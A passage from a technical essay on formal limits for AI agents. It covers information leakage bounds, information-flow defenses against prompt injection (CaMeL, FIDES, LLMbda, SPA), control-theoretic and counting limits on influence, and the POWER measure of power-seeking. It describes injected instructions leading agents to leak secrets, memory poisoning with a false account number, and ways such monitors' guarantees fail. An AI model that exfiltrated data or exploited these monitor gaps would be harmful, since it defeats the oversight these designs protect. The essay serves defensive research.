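| 2 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁸ |
| 3 | 2¹²⁰ | 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256 |
| 4 | 2¹⁶⁰ | 1 (no limit) |

The agent can reach these figures by spelling out the key from the beginning. It would finish with the fourth invoice of the fourth day. If the company replaces the key with a new random one every morning, the limit for each key stays at 2⁻⁸⁸.

We can also write this argument as a certificate. Let V be the observer's current chance of guessing the key, let k be the number of labels left, and let g = V × 4ᵏ. Each label has four possible values, so it multiplies V by at most 4 on average and reduces k by 1. The expected value of g therefore never rises, even if the observer writes some of the invoices in response to earlier labels.

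The bound depends on the key being random. If it were a password that the observer had a one in a million chance of guessing, ten labels could reveal it, because 4¹⁰ is just over a million.

Naming the whole secret is only one of the things an observer might want. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, allow for other aims, such as guessing part of the secret, a value close to it, or the secret itself within several tries. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of making guess w when the secret is x. The observer's best expected gain before seeing any output is

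V_g(π) = the largest Σ over x of π(x) g(w, x), for any guess w.

The expected gain after seeing the output, V_g(π, C), is the average of V_g over the observer's updated beliefs. If no gain is negative, the counting argument still holds, so V_g(π, C) ≤ n × V_g(π).

For example, an observer who can try 2²⁰ keys starts with a 2⁻¹⁰⁸ chance of finding the right one, and after a day of labels the chance is at most 2⁻⁶⁸. An observer who wants only the first four bits starts with a 1/16 chance of guessing them, and two labels can reveal them. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company is about to be sold, fits in a single label. A limit of 40 bits a day can therefore protect a long random key but not a short secret.

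### Leakage as a resource theory

Channels that handle the same secret already form a resource theory. The free operation is to process an output further without looking at the secret again. For example, a program that prints someone's full date of birth converts to one that prints only the year, but not the other way round. In general, B converts to A when

A = BR,

where R(y, z) is the probability of turning B's output y into the output z, and BR is the matrix product. Leaving the output alone is a form of processing, and two rounds of processing combine into one, so these conversions form a preorder.

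For every prior π and every gain function g, the expected gain V_g(π, ·) is a monotone, because someone who sees B's output can apply R and then follow the best strategy for A's output. Their expected gain is therefore at least as high as that of someone who sees A's output.

This result limits agents directly. Suppose the invoice agent can see the key only through a program that shows its last 8 bits. Everything the agent sends is a processed version of that program's output, and the agent's policy corresponds to R. So no policy can leak more than the program does, whatever the observer wants to know. The chance of guessing the whole key stays at or below 2⁻¹²⁰ even after years of labels. If the program were noisy, each new reading would be a further resource, because the agent could average many readings.

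McIver and colleagues prove the converse. Suppose the secret and the outputs have finitely many possible values. If A never gives a higher expected gain than B, for any prior and any gain function that has finitely many guesses and takes values between 0 and 1, then A = BR for some R. The expected gains therefore form a complete set of monotones. David Blackwell proved an equivalent theorem about statistical experiments in the early 1950s, and the order is generally called the Blackwell order.

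The proof is geometric and treats each table as a point with one coordinate for every entry. The points BR, for every possible R, form a closed set with no dents or holes. If A lies outside this set, a flat surface separates A from it. The surface's coefficients, shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, define a gain function under which A gives a higher gain than B. The proof works with all secrets equally likely, so gains under that one prior form a complete set.

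One-try guessing alone does not. McIver and colleagues give the following pair of channels, where the secret could be which of three suppliers will win a contract:

| Winner | A, output 1 | A, output 2 | B, output 1 | B, output 2 | B, output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Supplier 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Supplier 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

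Whatever the prior, an observer using A is never more likely to name the winner correctly than one using B. If all three suppliers are equally likely to win, the observer names the winner with probability 17/36 using A and 18/36 using B. But an observer who only wants to know whether supplier 3 will win is right with probability 25/36 using A and 24/36 using B. Neither channel can be converted into the other, so a company choosing between them has to know which question its competitors care about.

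The theory doesn't account for computing time, so an encrypted file can count as a complete leak if unlimited computation would decrypt it. This makes the bounds conservative, just as treating all of an agent's computation as free does.

### Proofs for language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents use information-flow control mainly against prompt injection, which is an attack that hides instructions in untrusted text. FIDES and CaMeL, both from 2025, enforce their rules outside the model. FIDES keeps a tag for everything the planning model has read and checks each tool call against that tag. CaMeL uses two models. The first writes a program from the user's request and never sees untrusted text, while the second reads the text but cannot call tools. CaMeL also records the source and permitted readers of each value.

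Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also point out that all such systems depend on someone assigning the first tags correctly. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system will treat it as the user's own.

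According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent design, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem. They prove a noninterference theorem for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. LLMbda programs can send messages to a model, hold separate conversations with it, and run code that it writes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run.

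A model's reply may depend on anything in its conversation, so LLMbda gives the reply all of the conversation's marks. If the invoice agent opened the key folder, every later label in that conversation would carry S. The agent can avoid this by opening the folder in a separate conversation.

The exact statement has to deal with both chance and unfinished runs. Let μ₀(y) and μ₁(y) be the probabilities that a run ends with the observer seeing y, under two different secrets. Each list may add up to less than 1, because some runs may never finish. The theorem is that some list ω, which also adds up to at most 1, satisfies

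μ₀(y) ≤ ω(y) and μ₁(y) ≤ ω(y) for every y.

If every run finishes, μ₀ and μ₁ both sum to 1, so both equal ω and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing. For example, a program that prints the secret bit half the time and hangs otherwise satisfies the condition, with ω giving 1/2 to each bit, even though half of its runs reveal the secret. LLMbda counts runs it stops for breaking a rule as unfinished, so frequent stops weaken the guarantee.

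Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted, cannot weaken the protection of secrets. Both theorems hold even if an attacker controls what the model writes. They assume that the probabilities of the model's replies depend only on the conversation, and that all data sources are inside the program. To apply the theorems to a real agent, developers must also tag sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

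To see whether such an agent is useful, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori and ran it with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first tests its code in a simulated bank, because error messages from real data would mark its next attempt as untrusted. In 1,296 attacked runs, the attacker succeeded twice. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack was easy to resist because it needed a tool that the agent's code for the task would never call.

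Endorsement made both successful attacks possible, but Randori completed fewer tasks when it could not endorse data. Its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. CaMeL completed about 70% of the same tasks with its rules switched off and 37.5% with them on.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Declassification requires someone to write a rule for each task. Dongol avoids this by comparing the agent with a reference agent that never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Both agents follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either reads any untrusted text, and the same monitor allows or refuses each tool call.

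An agent is relatively secure if an attacker watching it can tell apart only those pairs of possible secrets that an attacker could also tell apart by watching the reference agent. The attacker may send the two agents different text. The calendar assistant passes even if an injected instruction makes it reveal the user's free hours, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed them too. It fails if the instruction makes it send a password reset code, which the reference agent never sends.

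Dongol proves that any plan is relatively secure if the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never grants those tools again. Suppose an agent looks up an account number and then summarises an email that tells it to fetch a web address containing the number. If the monitor has revoked the fetching tool, the agent may still try to fetch the address, but nothing reaches the attacker.

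The proof, in outline, is that the model can obey an instruction only after reading it, and by then the monitor refuses the call. The refusal changes nothing the attacker can see, and the plan continues from the same step, so the attacker sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown. The number of these tools the agent still holds works as a monotone, since it falls to zero at the first untrusted read and never rises again.

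The theorem holds for every plan, but it restricts the model and the attacker in several ways:

- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call. If it can start a whole program, the program must also run in a sandbox that discards its changes.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refusals. The definition also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one untrusted read and the next.
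- The run ends. For endless runs, Dongol also has to assume that the model cannot go on obeying for ever.

Revoking tools early can also make an agent useless. The invoice agent has to send labels after reading invoices, so revoking the label box when it reads the first invoice would stop it from doing its job. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses everything also passes the test.

Alternatively, a person can approve each message. If the approval covers whatever the agent sends next, an injected instruction can make the agent send something else. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can see when messages are sent may still learn something from the timing.

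Relative security does not limit how much leaks. In one of Dongol's examples, the reference agent tells the attacker whether a single guess at a secret is right, but an injected instruction makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets there is some guess that tells them apart. If the secret were a 128-bit key, the attacker would learn the whole key instead of whether one guess was right. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which this agent fails because the attacker's text for the reference agent cannot depend on the secrets. The theorem about revoking tools holds under the stricter version too.

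Removing a permission can also turn a relatively secure agent into an insecure one. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker on purpose, and an injected instruction leaks the same secret by another route. If the company removes the tool the plan uses, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the injected leak counts as a breach. In a resource theory, by contrast, removing a free operation never raises the yield, so an old upper bound still holds.

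### Agents that remember

Agents that keep data between requests need tags that last as long as the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that stores the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The attacker gets the money even if the agent ignores every hidden instruction, because the account number itself is false.

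The SPA system calls its planning model once per request, before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with only six kinds of step, so a program can check every flow of data in advance. Data may go to a tool only if the tool is cleared for that level of secrecy and the data are at least as trustworthy as the tool requires. If any step fails this test, SPA rejects the whole plan. It does not let the model try again, because the model could otherwise revise an unsafe plan little by little until it passed.

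SPA stores each result with its tag. On later days, the planning model sees only a description of the result, such as "details of the Acme invoice". If a plan uses the content, the content keeps its original tag, so the account number from Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version of it in which later requests depend on earlier ones. The checks reduced the success rate of one standard attack to zero on the first and 0.2% on the second, but they also stopped many ordinary tasks:

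| | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because SPA does not pass untrusted data to tools that require trusted data. Many legitimate tasks depend on doing this, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. Memory was a smaller problem, since plans that needed an available earlier result retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the checks and 89.9% with them.

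## From information to effects

Information-flow control can limit the invoice agent to 40 bits a day, but a short message can have large effects. The label "approve" carries 2 bits but can move €1,000. If the same label opened the gates of a dam, it would still carry 2 bits. Whether a limit on bits also limits what an agent can cause depends on how we measure effects.

### What a controller gains by looking

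Control theorists study devices that steer a system, such as thermostats and autopilots. A controller with feedback measures the system before choosing an action, while a blind controller, such as a heater on a timer, acts without measuring. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd work out how much feedback can improve on blind control. They measure success by the fall in the system's entropy, since a controller that keeps a room at 20 degrees leaves little uncertainty about the temperature.

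Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, C the action, and X′ the state afterwards. The entropy removed is H(X) − H(X′). The information the controller gathers is the mutual information I(X;C), which is how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about X on average. For a blind controller it is zero. The theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback removes and ΔH_open is the most that a blind controller could remove. So each bit of information allows the controller to remove at most one extra bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd compare such a controller to Maxwell's demon.

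In their main example, the system is a single bit, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it (a controlled-NOT gate). Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A blind controller can't reduce the bit's entropy, because both values are still equally likely after a flip. A controller that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the bit always ends as 0. This controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy.

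A later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, the bit ends as 1 equally often, which leaves about 0.5 bits of entropy. The sensor provides about 0.5 bits of information, so the controller again removes exactly as much entropy as the theorem allows.

The later paper also has a simple proof, which treats a controller with feedback as a collection of blind ones. Take only the cases in which the controller chooses a particular action c. In those cases it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose c would do, so it removes at most ΔH_open. Averaging over all the actions gives

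H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). The theorem follows because H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

This proof requires ΔH_open to be the best blind result over every possible starting distribution, because the cases that lead the controller to choose c may be quite different from the cases as a whole. The first paper does not specify the starting distribution, but the later one does.

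*Proof Explained*, a forum post about the theorem, gives an example in which this matters. The state and the action are both strings of five bits. If they match, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two strings, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that sees the state can remove all of this entropy with 1 bit of information. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and leaves at least 3.48 bits, which is 2.48 more than at the start. If we set ΔH_open to −2.48, the theorem would imply that a controller with 1 bit of information must add at least 1.48 bits of entropy, which is false. Over all starting distributions the best blind result is 0, and using that value gives the correct limit of 1 bit removed.

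### Limits on steering

The invoice agent may read any amount of data, but that information counts here only if it affects the labels. The day's twenty labels have an entropy of at most 40 bits, so I(X;C) cannot exceed 40 bits if the agent sends them in one batch.

The same limit holds if the agent watches the effect of each label before choosing the next. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) describes how to count information when a controller acts repeatedly. At each step, only information that earlier actions did not already reflect can remove further entropy. The total of this information over all steps is at most the entropy of the whole sequence of actions, which is again 40 bits for a day's labels.

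This can rule out outcomes that require constant steering. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties keep growing. If every available action lets the uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, the controller needs at least λ bits of new information per step to hold the system steady. For example, suppose uncertainty about a drone's position doubles every second under any fixed command. Keeping the drone on course takes at least 1 bit per second, or 86,400 bits a day, so no policy could do it through 20 labels.

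An auditor could also use the theorem in reverse to detect that an agent has information. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a matching action turns the state into 00000 and any other action leaves it unchanged. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit of entropy here. If an auditor sees a controller remove 2.17 bits, the controller must be using at least 1.17 bits of information. The controller in the example reads four of the five bits, so this lower bound is correct but low.

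### Why entropy is a poor measure of harm

Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting a system's entropy. Harm is even less closely related to entropy than control is. An agent that moves €1 million from one known account to another does not change the entropy, because everyone who knew where the money was before can know where it is afterwards. Scrambling a hospital's records raises entropy. Wiping an archive lowers it, but a blind agent can do the same if there is a "delete everything" command, so ΔH_open is already as large as the archive's entropy and the theorem provides no protection.

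*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that compares ways of measuring how strongly an agent steers the world, describes a result by the researcher John Wentworth that makes the relation more precise. Give each outcome x a score u(x), such as the harm it does. Now define a target distribution M in which the probability of x is proportional to 2 to the power u(x), so that more harmful outcomes are more likely. Raising the expected score is then equivalent to lowering the cross-entropy between the actual outcomes and M, which is

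−Σ p(x) log₂ M(x).

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the outcomes plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far their distribution is from the target. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits only reductions in entropy. Moving money between two known accounts changes only the divergence, so the theorem does not apply to such a transfer.

Directly replacing entropy with expected harm throughout the theorem does not solve this problem, though *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility as a subject for further work. The blind optimum covers every starting situation, and expected harm is an average over starting situations, so the blind optimum becomes the harm that the worst action does in the worst situation. No agent can do more harm than that, so the information term adds nothing to the bound.

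For particular machines, researchers have found limits on performance itself. Cao and Feito report such limits for the flashing ratchet, a device that pushes microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. If the controller gathers I bits per step, feedback can increase the flow of particles by at most a constant times √I, and the power output by at most another constant times I. Even a little information may therefore matter, since the bound on the extra flow from a hundredth of a bit is a tenth of the bound for a whole bit. The constants depend on the device, and Cao and Feito describe finding general limits of this kind as an open problem.

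No single conversion rate between information and effects can hold for every system. Wentworth asked on a forum how many bits of optimization (roughly, of steering the world) one bit of observation could unlock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) reports the answer as "arbitrarily many".

A lock shows how this can happen. Suppose a connection forwards a million-bit message only if it comes with the correct random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through per attempt, on average, while one who knows it gets a million bits through. Fifty bits of knowledge therefore add a million bits of influence. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. If the message can overwrite a million-bit archive, their blind optimum already includes the case in which the blind sender's fixed guess happens to be correct.

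### Counting messages

A cruder argument limits the probability of harm directly. Suppose an agent can send only N different sequences of messages and has no other influence on the world. Let p be the chance of the protected outcome under the best fixed sequence, meaning one that somebody writes down in advance and sends whatever happens. Then

for every policy π: probability of the outcome ≤ N × p.

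To prove this, let w be everything the agent does not control, such as the text of the invoices, the clerk's habits and the result of every coin toss. For each sequence m, let E_m be the set of all w for which sending m would lead to the outcome. Even if the agent knows w perfectly and chooses m to suit it, the outcome can occur only if w belongs to at least one of the sets E_m. The probability of belonging to at least one of several sets is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). Here the sum has N terms, each at most p, so the probability of the outcome is at most Np.

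The clerk may react to the first labels before the agent sends the rest. The proof covers this case if w includes how the clerk would react to every possible series of labels. Touchette and Lloyd similarly represent a noisy process as a random choice among processes without noise.

The probabilities of w must not depend on the agent's policy. This assumption would fail if an accomplice read the agent's code and changed the locks to suit it. The bound would also fail if the agent could influence the world through the timing of its labels, because N would then be too small.

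For the invoice agent, N is 2⁴⁰ per day:

| Chance under the best fixed sequence | Bound for every policy |
|---|---|
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 (no limit) |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 1 (no limit) |

For example, suppose the company picks a random 60-bit code for its safe every morning. A badly designed program scrambles the day's labels into a 60-bit number and tries that number on the safe. Any fixed sequence of labels has a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of opening it. The 2⁴⁰ possible sequences can produce only about a millionth of the possible codes, so on almost every day, an agent that knows the code still can't enter it. If the code had only 30 bits, about a thousand sequences would open the safe on a typical day, and an agent that knew the code could choose any of them.

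The bound can be exact. If the code has 40 bits and every sequence of labels produces a different code, each fixed sequence succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, while an agent that knows the code always succeeds.

Designers can therefore make a dangerous operation require a random code 20 bits longer than everything the agent can send. The agent then has at most about a one in a million chance of triggering the operation, even if the code leaks. The company must choose a new code for each period over which it counts the agent's output. If the 60-bit code stayed the same for two days, the agent could send 80 bits and the code would no longer provide a limit.

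The same count of sequences limits how much the labels can reveal about a secret. For effects, however, the limit also depends on what one fixed message can do. If all the invoices are for the full €1,000, a fixed sequence of 20 approvals is certain to pay out €20,000, so p is 1 and the counting bound is useless. The certificate that tracks the money gives a much better bound in this case. A launch button that responds to a single label also has p = 1.

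The bound weakens quickly as the agent's output grows, because each extra label multiplies it by four. An agent that writes a 1,000-character message using only 26 letters and the space can choose among 27¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, or about 2⁴⁷⁵⁵. The bound would then be useful only if every fixed text had less than a 2⁻⁴⁷⁵⁵ chance of causing the outcome. Random codes can make chances that small, but nobody could justify such a figure for a human reader, or even 2⁻⁶⁰ for a clerk who might misread a label.

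### Bits of optimization

The proof of the counting bound also gives a tighter version. The sum of the N probabilities equals N times their average, and the average is the chance of the outcome if someone picks the labels at random. So no policy can make an outcome more than N times as likely as random labels would.

This is close to a measure in the forum post *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure uses the probability that a random selection would produce a result at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. Optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over this probability, so a one-in-a-million result represents about 20 bits. If random labels are the baseline, an invoice agent that is certain to reach its target exerts at most 40 bits of optimization a day.

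The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a program that always sends "hold", any payment has probability zero and so represents infinitely many bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much an outcome matters. Sending one exact sequence of 20 labels takes 40 bits even if every invoice is for a cent, while approving one particular invoice for €1,000 takes only 2 bits.

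Some definitions average the number of bits over many runs, but an average is unreliable for assessing rare disasters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how far the agent's labels, taken together with the state of the world, depart from random labels. With 2⁴⁰ possible label sequences, this divergence is at most 40 bits. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, further processing cannot increase it, so the divergence in the agent's effects is also at most 40 bits, however many people and programs process the labels.

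Suppose random labels would cause an outcome with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. The limit on divergence allows an agent to cause it with a probability of about 68%, whereas the counting bound allows only one in a million. The divergence limit is looser because it constrains only the average, and an agent could average 40 bits by using 60 bits on two days out of three and none on the third. The label box rules this out by limiting the agent to 40 bits every day.

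### Influence that an experiment can miss

We can also study how an outcome depends on an agent's choices without asking how likely or harmful it is. Ansanelli, Zjawin and colleagues (2025), in *The resource theory of causal influence and knowledge of causal influence*, treat this dependence as a resource. They published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. In its simplest form, the resources are functions that take a cause X to an effect Y. If both can only be 0 or 1, there are four functions:

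| Function | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Does X influence Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Reset to 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The free operations process the input before it reaches the function and the output after it leaves. They may not carry information about the input around the function, because that would create a new influence. For example, a free operation can turn the identity into a flip by flipping its output, or into a reset by ignoring its output and always returning 0, but no free operation can turn a reset into the identity.

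If we know which function is acting, the number of different outputs it can produce is the only monotone we need to determine whether it can be converted into another function, even for variables with more than two values. Processing can merge outputs but cannot separate cases that the function has already merged, so this number never rises. Conversely, with the right processing, a function can imitate any other that has as many different outputs or fewer. An agent with N possible sequences of messages can therefore choose among at most N different futures in any given state of the world, and the counting bound relies on this fact.

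Suppose a clerk tosses a hidden coin for each invoice, so the function from the agent's label to the clerk's action is uncertain. In one company, the clerk follows the label on heads and does the opposite on tails, an equal mix of identity and flip. In another, the clerk ignores the label, pays on heads and refuses on tails, an equal mix of the two resets.

| | Identity or flip | Reset to "pay" or "refuse" |
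|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment if the label is "approve" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of payment if the label is "reject" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the agent can get an invoice paid if it sees the coin first | 1 | 1/2 |

An auditor who sends labels at random and records the payments cannot tell the two companies apart, however many invoices the test includes, because the labels appear to make no difference in either. But an agent that can see the coin decides every payment in the first company, while in the second it only knows in advance what the clerk will do. Ansanelli and colleagues therefore treat the probabilities of the functions as the resource, rather than the statistics an experiment would record.

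Touchette and Lloyd's controlled-NOT example has the same structure as the first company. The unknown starting bit determines whether the final bit equals the controller's choice or its opposite, so a controller that can't see the starting bit achieves nothing, and one that can see it has complete control. The one-time pad also works this way, with the random key in place of the clerk's coin.

### Three monotones for two-valued variables

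Ansanelli and colleagues identify a complete set of three monotones for uncertain functions between two-valued variables. A short calculation gives one such set if the agent may choose its free operations at random with any probabilities. Let i, f, r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of identity, flip, reset to 0 and reset to 1, and let s = i + f.

| Monotone | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of influence | s | How likely it is that X makes any difference to Y |
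| Knowledge of direction | (larger of i and f − smaller of i and f) / s | 1 if we know which way the influence works, 0 if identity and flip are equally likely |
| Predictability of resets | s / (s + 2 × smaller of r₀ and r₁) | 1 if only one kind of reset is possible, and lower if both are |

If s is 0, all three monotones are 0.

To see that none of them can rise, suppose a free operation keeps the function with probability λ, perhaps swapping 0 and 1 in its input or output, and otherwise returns a constant. (Holding the input constant also turns the function into a reset, so it achieves nothing that returning constants could not.) The operation has these effects:

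- The chance of influence becomes λs.
- The gap between i and f becomes at most λ times the old gap.
- The gap between r₀ and r₁ becomes at most λ times the old gap, plus 1 − λ from the new constants.

The first effect implies that s cannot rise. Dividing the gap between i and f by the new chance of influence shows that the second monotone cannot rise. The third cannot rise by the same argument, because s plus twice the smaller reset probability always equals 1 minus the gap between the resets. The agent can reach every combination within these limits by choosing the right odds for each swap and constant, so the three monotones determine which conversions are possible.

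| Resource | Chance of influence | Knowledge of direction | Predictability of resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity or flip, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity or reset to 0, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity or either reset, each with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Either reset, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third resources are incomparable. One always has an influence but in an unknown direction, while the other has a known direction but works only half the time.

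Learning which function is acting is not a free operation. If the agent sees the clerk's coin, its knowledge of direction rises from 0 to 1, and a limit based on that monotone no longer holds. A designer who cannot rule out the agent seeing the coin should rely only on the chance of influence. By that measure, the agent already has full influence in the first company.

The theory so far covers two variables, one of which comes before the other, with no confounder (a hidden factor that affects both). The invoice agent is outside this setting because the text of an invoice can affect both the agent's label and the clerk's decision, which makes it a confounder unless the model includes it.

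Larger variables also cause difficulties. Ansanelli and colleagues give a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, for deciding whether one uncertain function converts to another, but the number of functions grows very quickly with the size of the variables. There are 2⁴ = 16 functions from one label to a yes-or-no outcome, and 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ from a day's labels, which is far too many for any computer to list.

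Even with unlimited computing power, these monotones would measure only how much an outcome depends on the agent, not how serious the outcome is. A label that switches on a lamp would have the same measured causal influence as one that opens a dam.

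## Formal definitions of power, tested as monotones

The monotones for causal influence measure how much an outcome depends on an agent, not what the agent could achieve with that influence. AI risk researchers have defined power more directly, as the ability to achieve many different goals. Such a measure can support a safety bound only if neither removing a permission nor taking a permitted action can ever raise it.

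### POWER

The POWER measure adds goals to a Markov decision process, the same model of states, actions and probabilities that the theorem about certificates uses. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so a low γ describes an impatient agent.

Write V*_R(s) for the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define

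POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of (V*_R(s) − R(s)).

The formula averages over a probability distribution of goals. It subtracts R(s) because the agent does not choose its starting state, and the factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of later rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the other state only every second step, its POWER is about 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

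Turner and colleagues use this framework to study which actions optimal agents tend to take. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action b. The main assumptions are:

- There are finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it follows an optimal policy.
- The futures open after a include a copy of those open after b. That is, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits that can follow b into one that can follow a.
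- From s, the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking a or b straight away, or an action with the same effect.

If our beliefs about the reward function are symmetric across states, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as b. For other beliefs, the theorem shows that, among all the ways to reshuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many make a more likely to be optimal than b as make b more likely than a.

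*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. The player can die now, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Dying is best in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four.

### Removing permissions and taking steps

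Removing actions cannot raise POWER. If an agent loses some of its actions and the rest work as before, its remaining policies are a subset of its earlier ones. The best value it can achieve for each goal therefore stays the same or falls. POWER subtracts the same R(s) as before from each of these values, averages the results and multiplies by a positive number, so it can't rise either.

Permitted actions, however, can raise it. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor that leads only to a hall, and the hall leads to three rooms that nobody can leave. With independent uniform rewards, POWER in the hall is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. One step back in the corridor, it is

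(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4,

because the agent has to spend the next step in the hall whatever its goal. For γ = 0.9 this is 0.725, so walking into the hall raises POWER from 0.725 to 0.75. POWER is therefore not a monotone.

The rise can be much larger over many steps. If the hall is 50 steps away, POWER at the start is about 0.501, barely higher than for an agent that has shut down, although nothing stops the agent from walking to the hall. Turner and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER differs by at most 1 − γ between two states that can each reach the other in one step. This limits the change in each step but not the total change over many steps.

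We can repair the measure by taking the highest POWER of any state the agent can reach, which is the yield construction with POWER as the score. Like any yield, the repaired measure cannot rise when the agent takes a permitted step or loses a permission.

The repaired measure has drawbacks. Computing it requires searching every reachable state. It also ignores probability, so an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code to the hall scores the full 3/4. And if the agent can get from any state to any other, the measure has the same value in every state.

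Another way to avoid the problem with probability is to remove the discounting. If only the long-run average reward counts, each goal's best value cannot rise on average, for the same reason that the greatest chance of reaching a protected outcome cannot. The agent guessing the code then scores only slightly above 1/2, and its score jumps to 3/4 only if it guesses right. But without discounting, an ability that takes a century to use counts as much as one the agent can use today.

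### Average power and a particular harm

Even a repaired measure may not limit the harm a designer cares about. Suppose an agent's run finishes in one of k end states, the agent can choose which, and the rewards are independent and uniform. There is no discounting. The largest of k draws is below x with probability xᵏ, so the average best value is

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1).

Suppose the protected outcome is that the agent wipes the company's accounts:

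| End states the agent can reach | Average best value | Greatest chance that it wipes the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| File a report, shut down, wipe the accounts | 3/4 | 1 |
| File a report, shut down | 2/3 | 0 |
| File a report | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wipe the accounts | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any of 99 harmless states | 0.99 | 0 |

Cutting three end states to one lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, whichever state remains. If the accounts are wiped in that state, the restrictions have made the harm certain. The agent with 99 harmless options has far more power but poses no danger to the accounts.

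An average does limit a particular harm if the goals include that harm. Suppose no reward is negative, and the distribution gives weight w to the goal "wipe the accounts", which is worth 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. If v is the greatest chance of that outcome, the average best value is at least w × v, so

v ≤ average best value / w.

With independent uniform rewards, this exact goal has zero weight, so there is no bound. When w = 1, the average best value is v itself. To make average power informative about one harm, we therefore have to stop averaging over other goals.

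### Empowerment and attainable utility preservation

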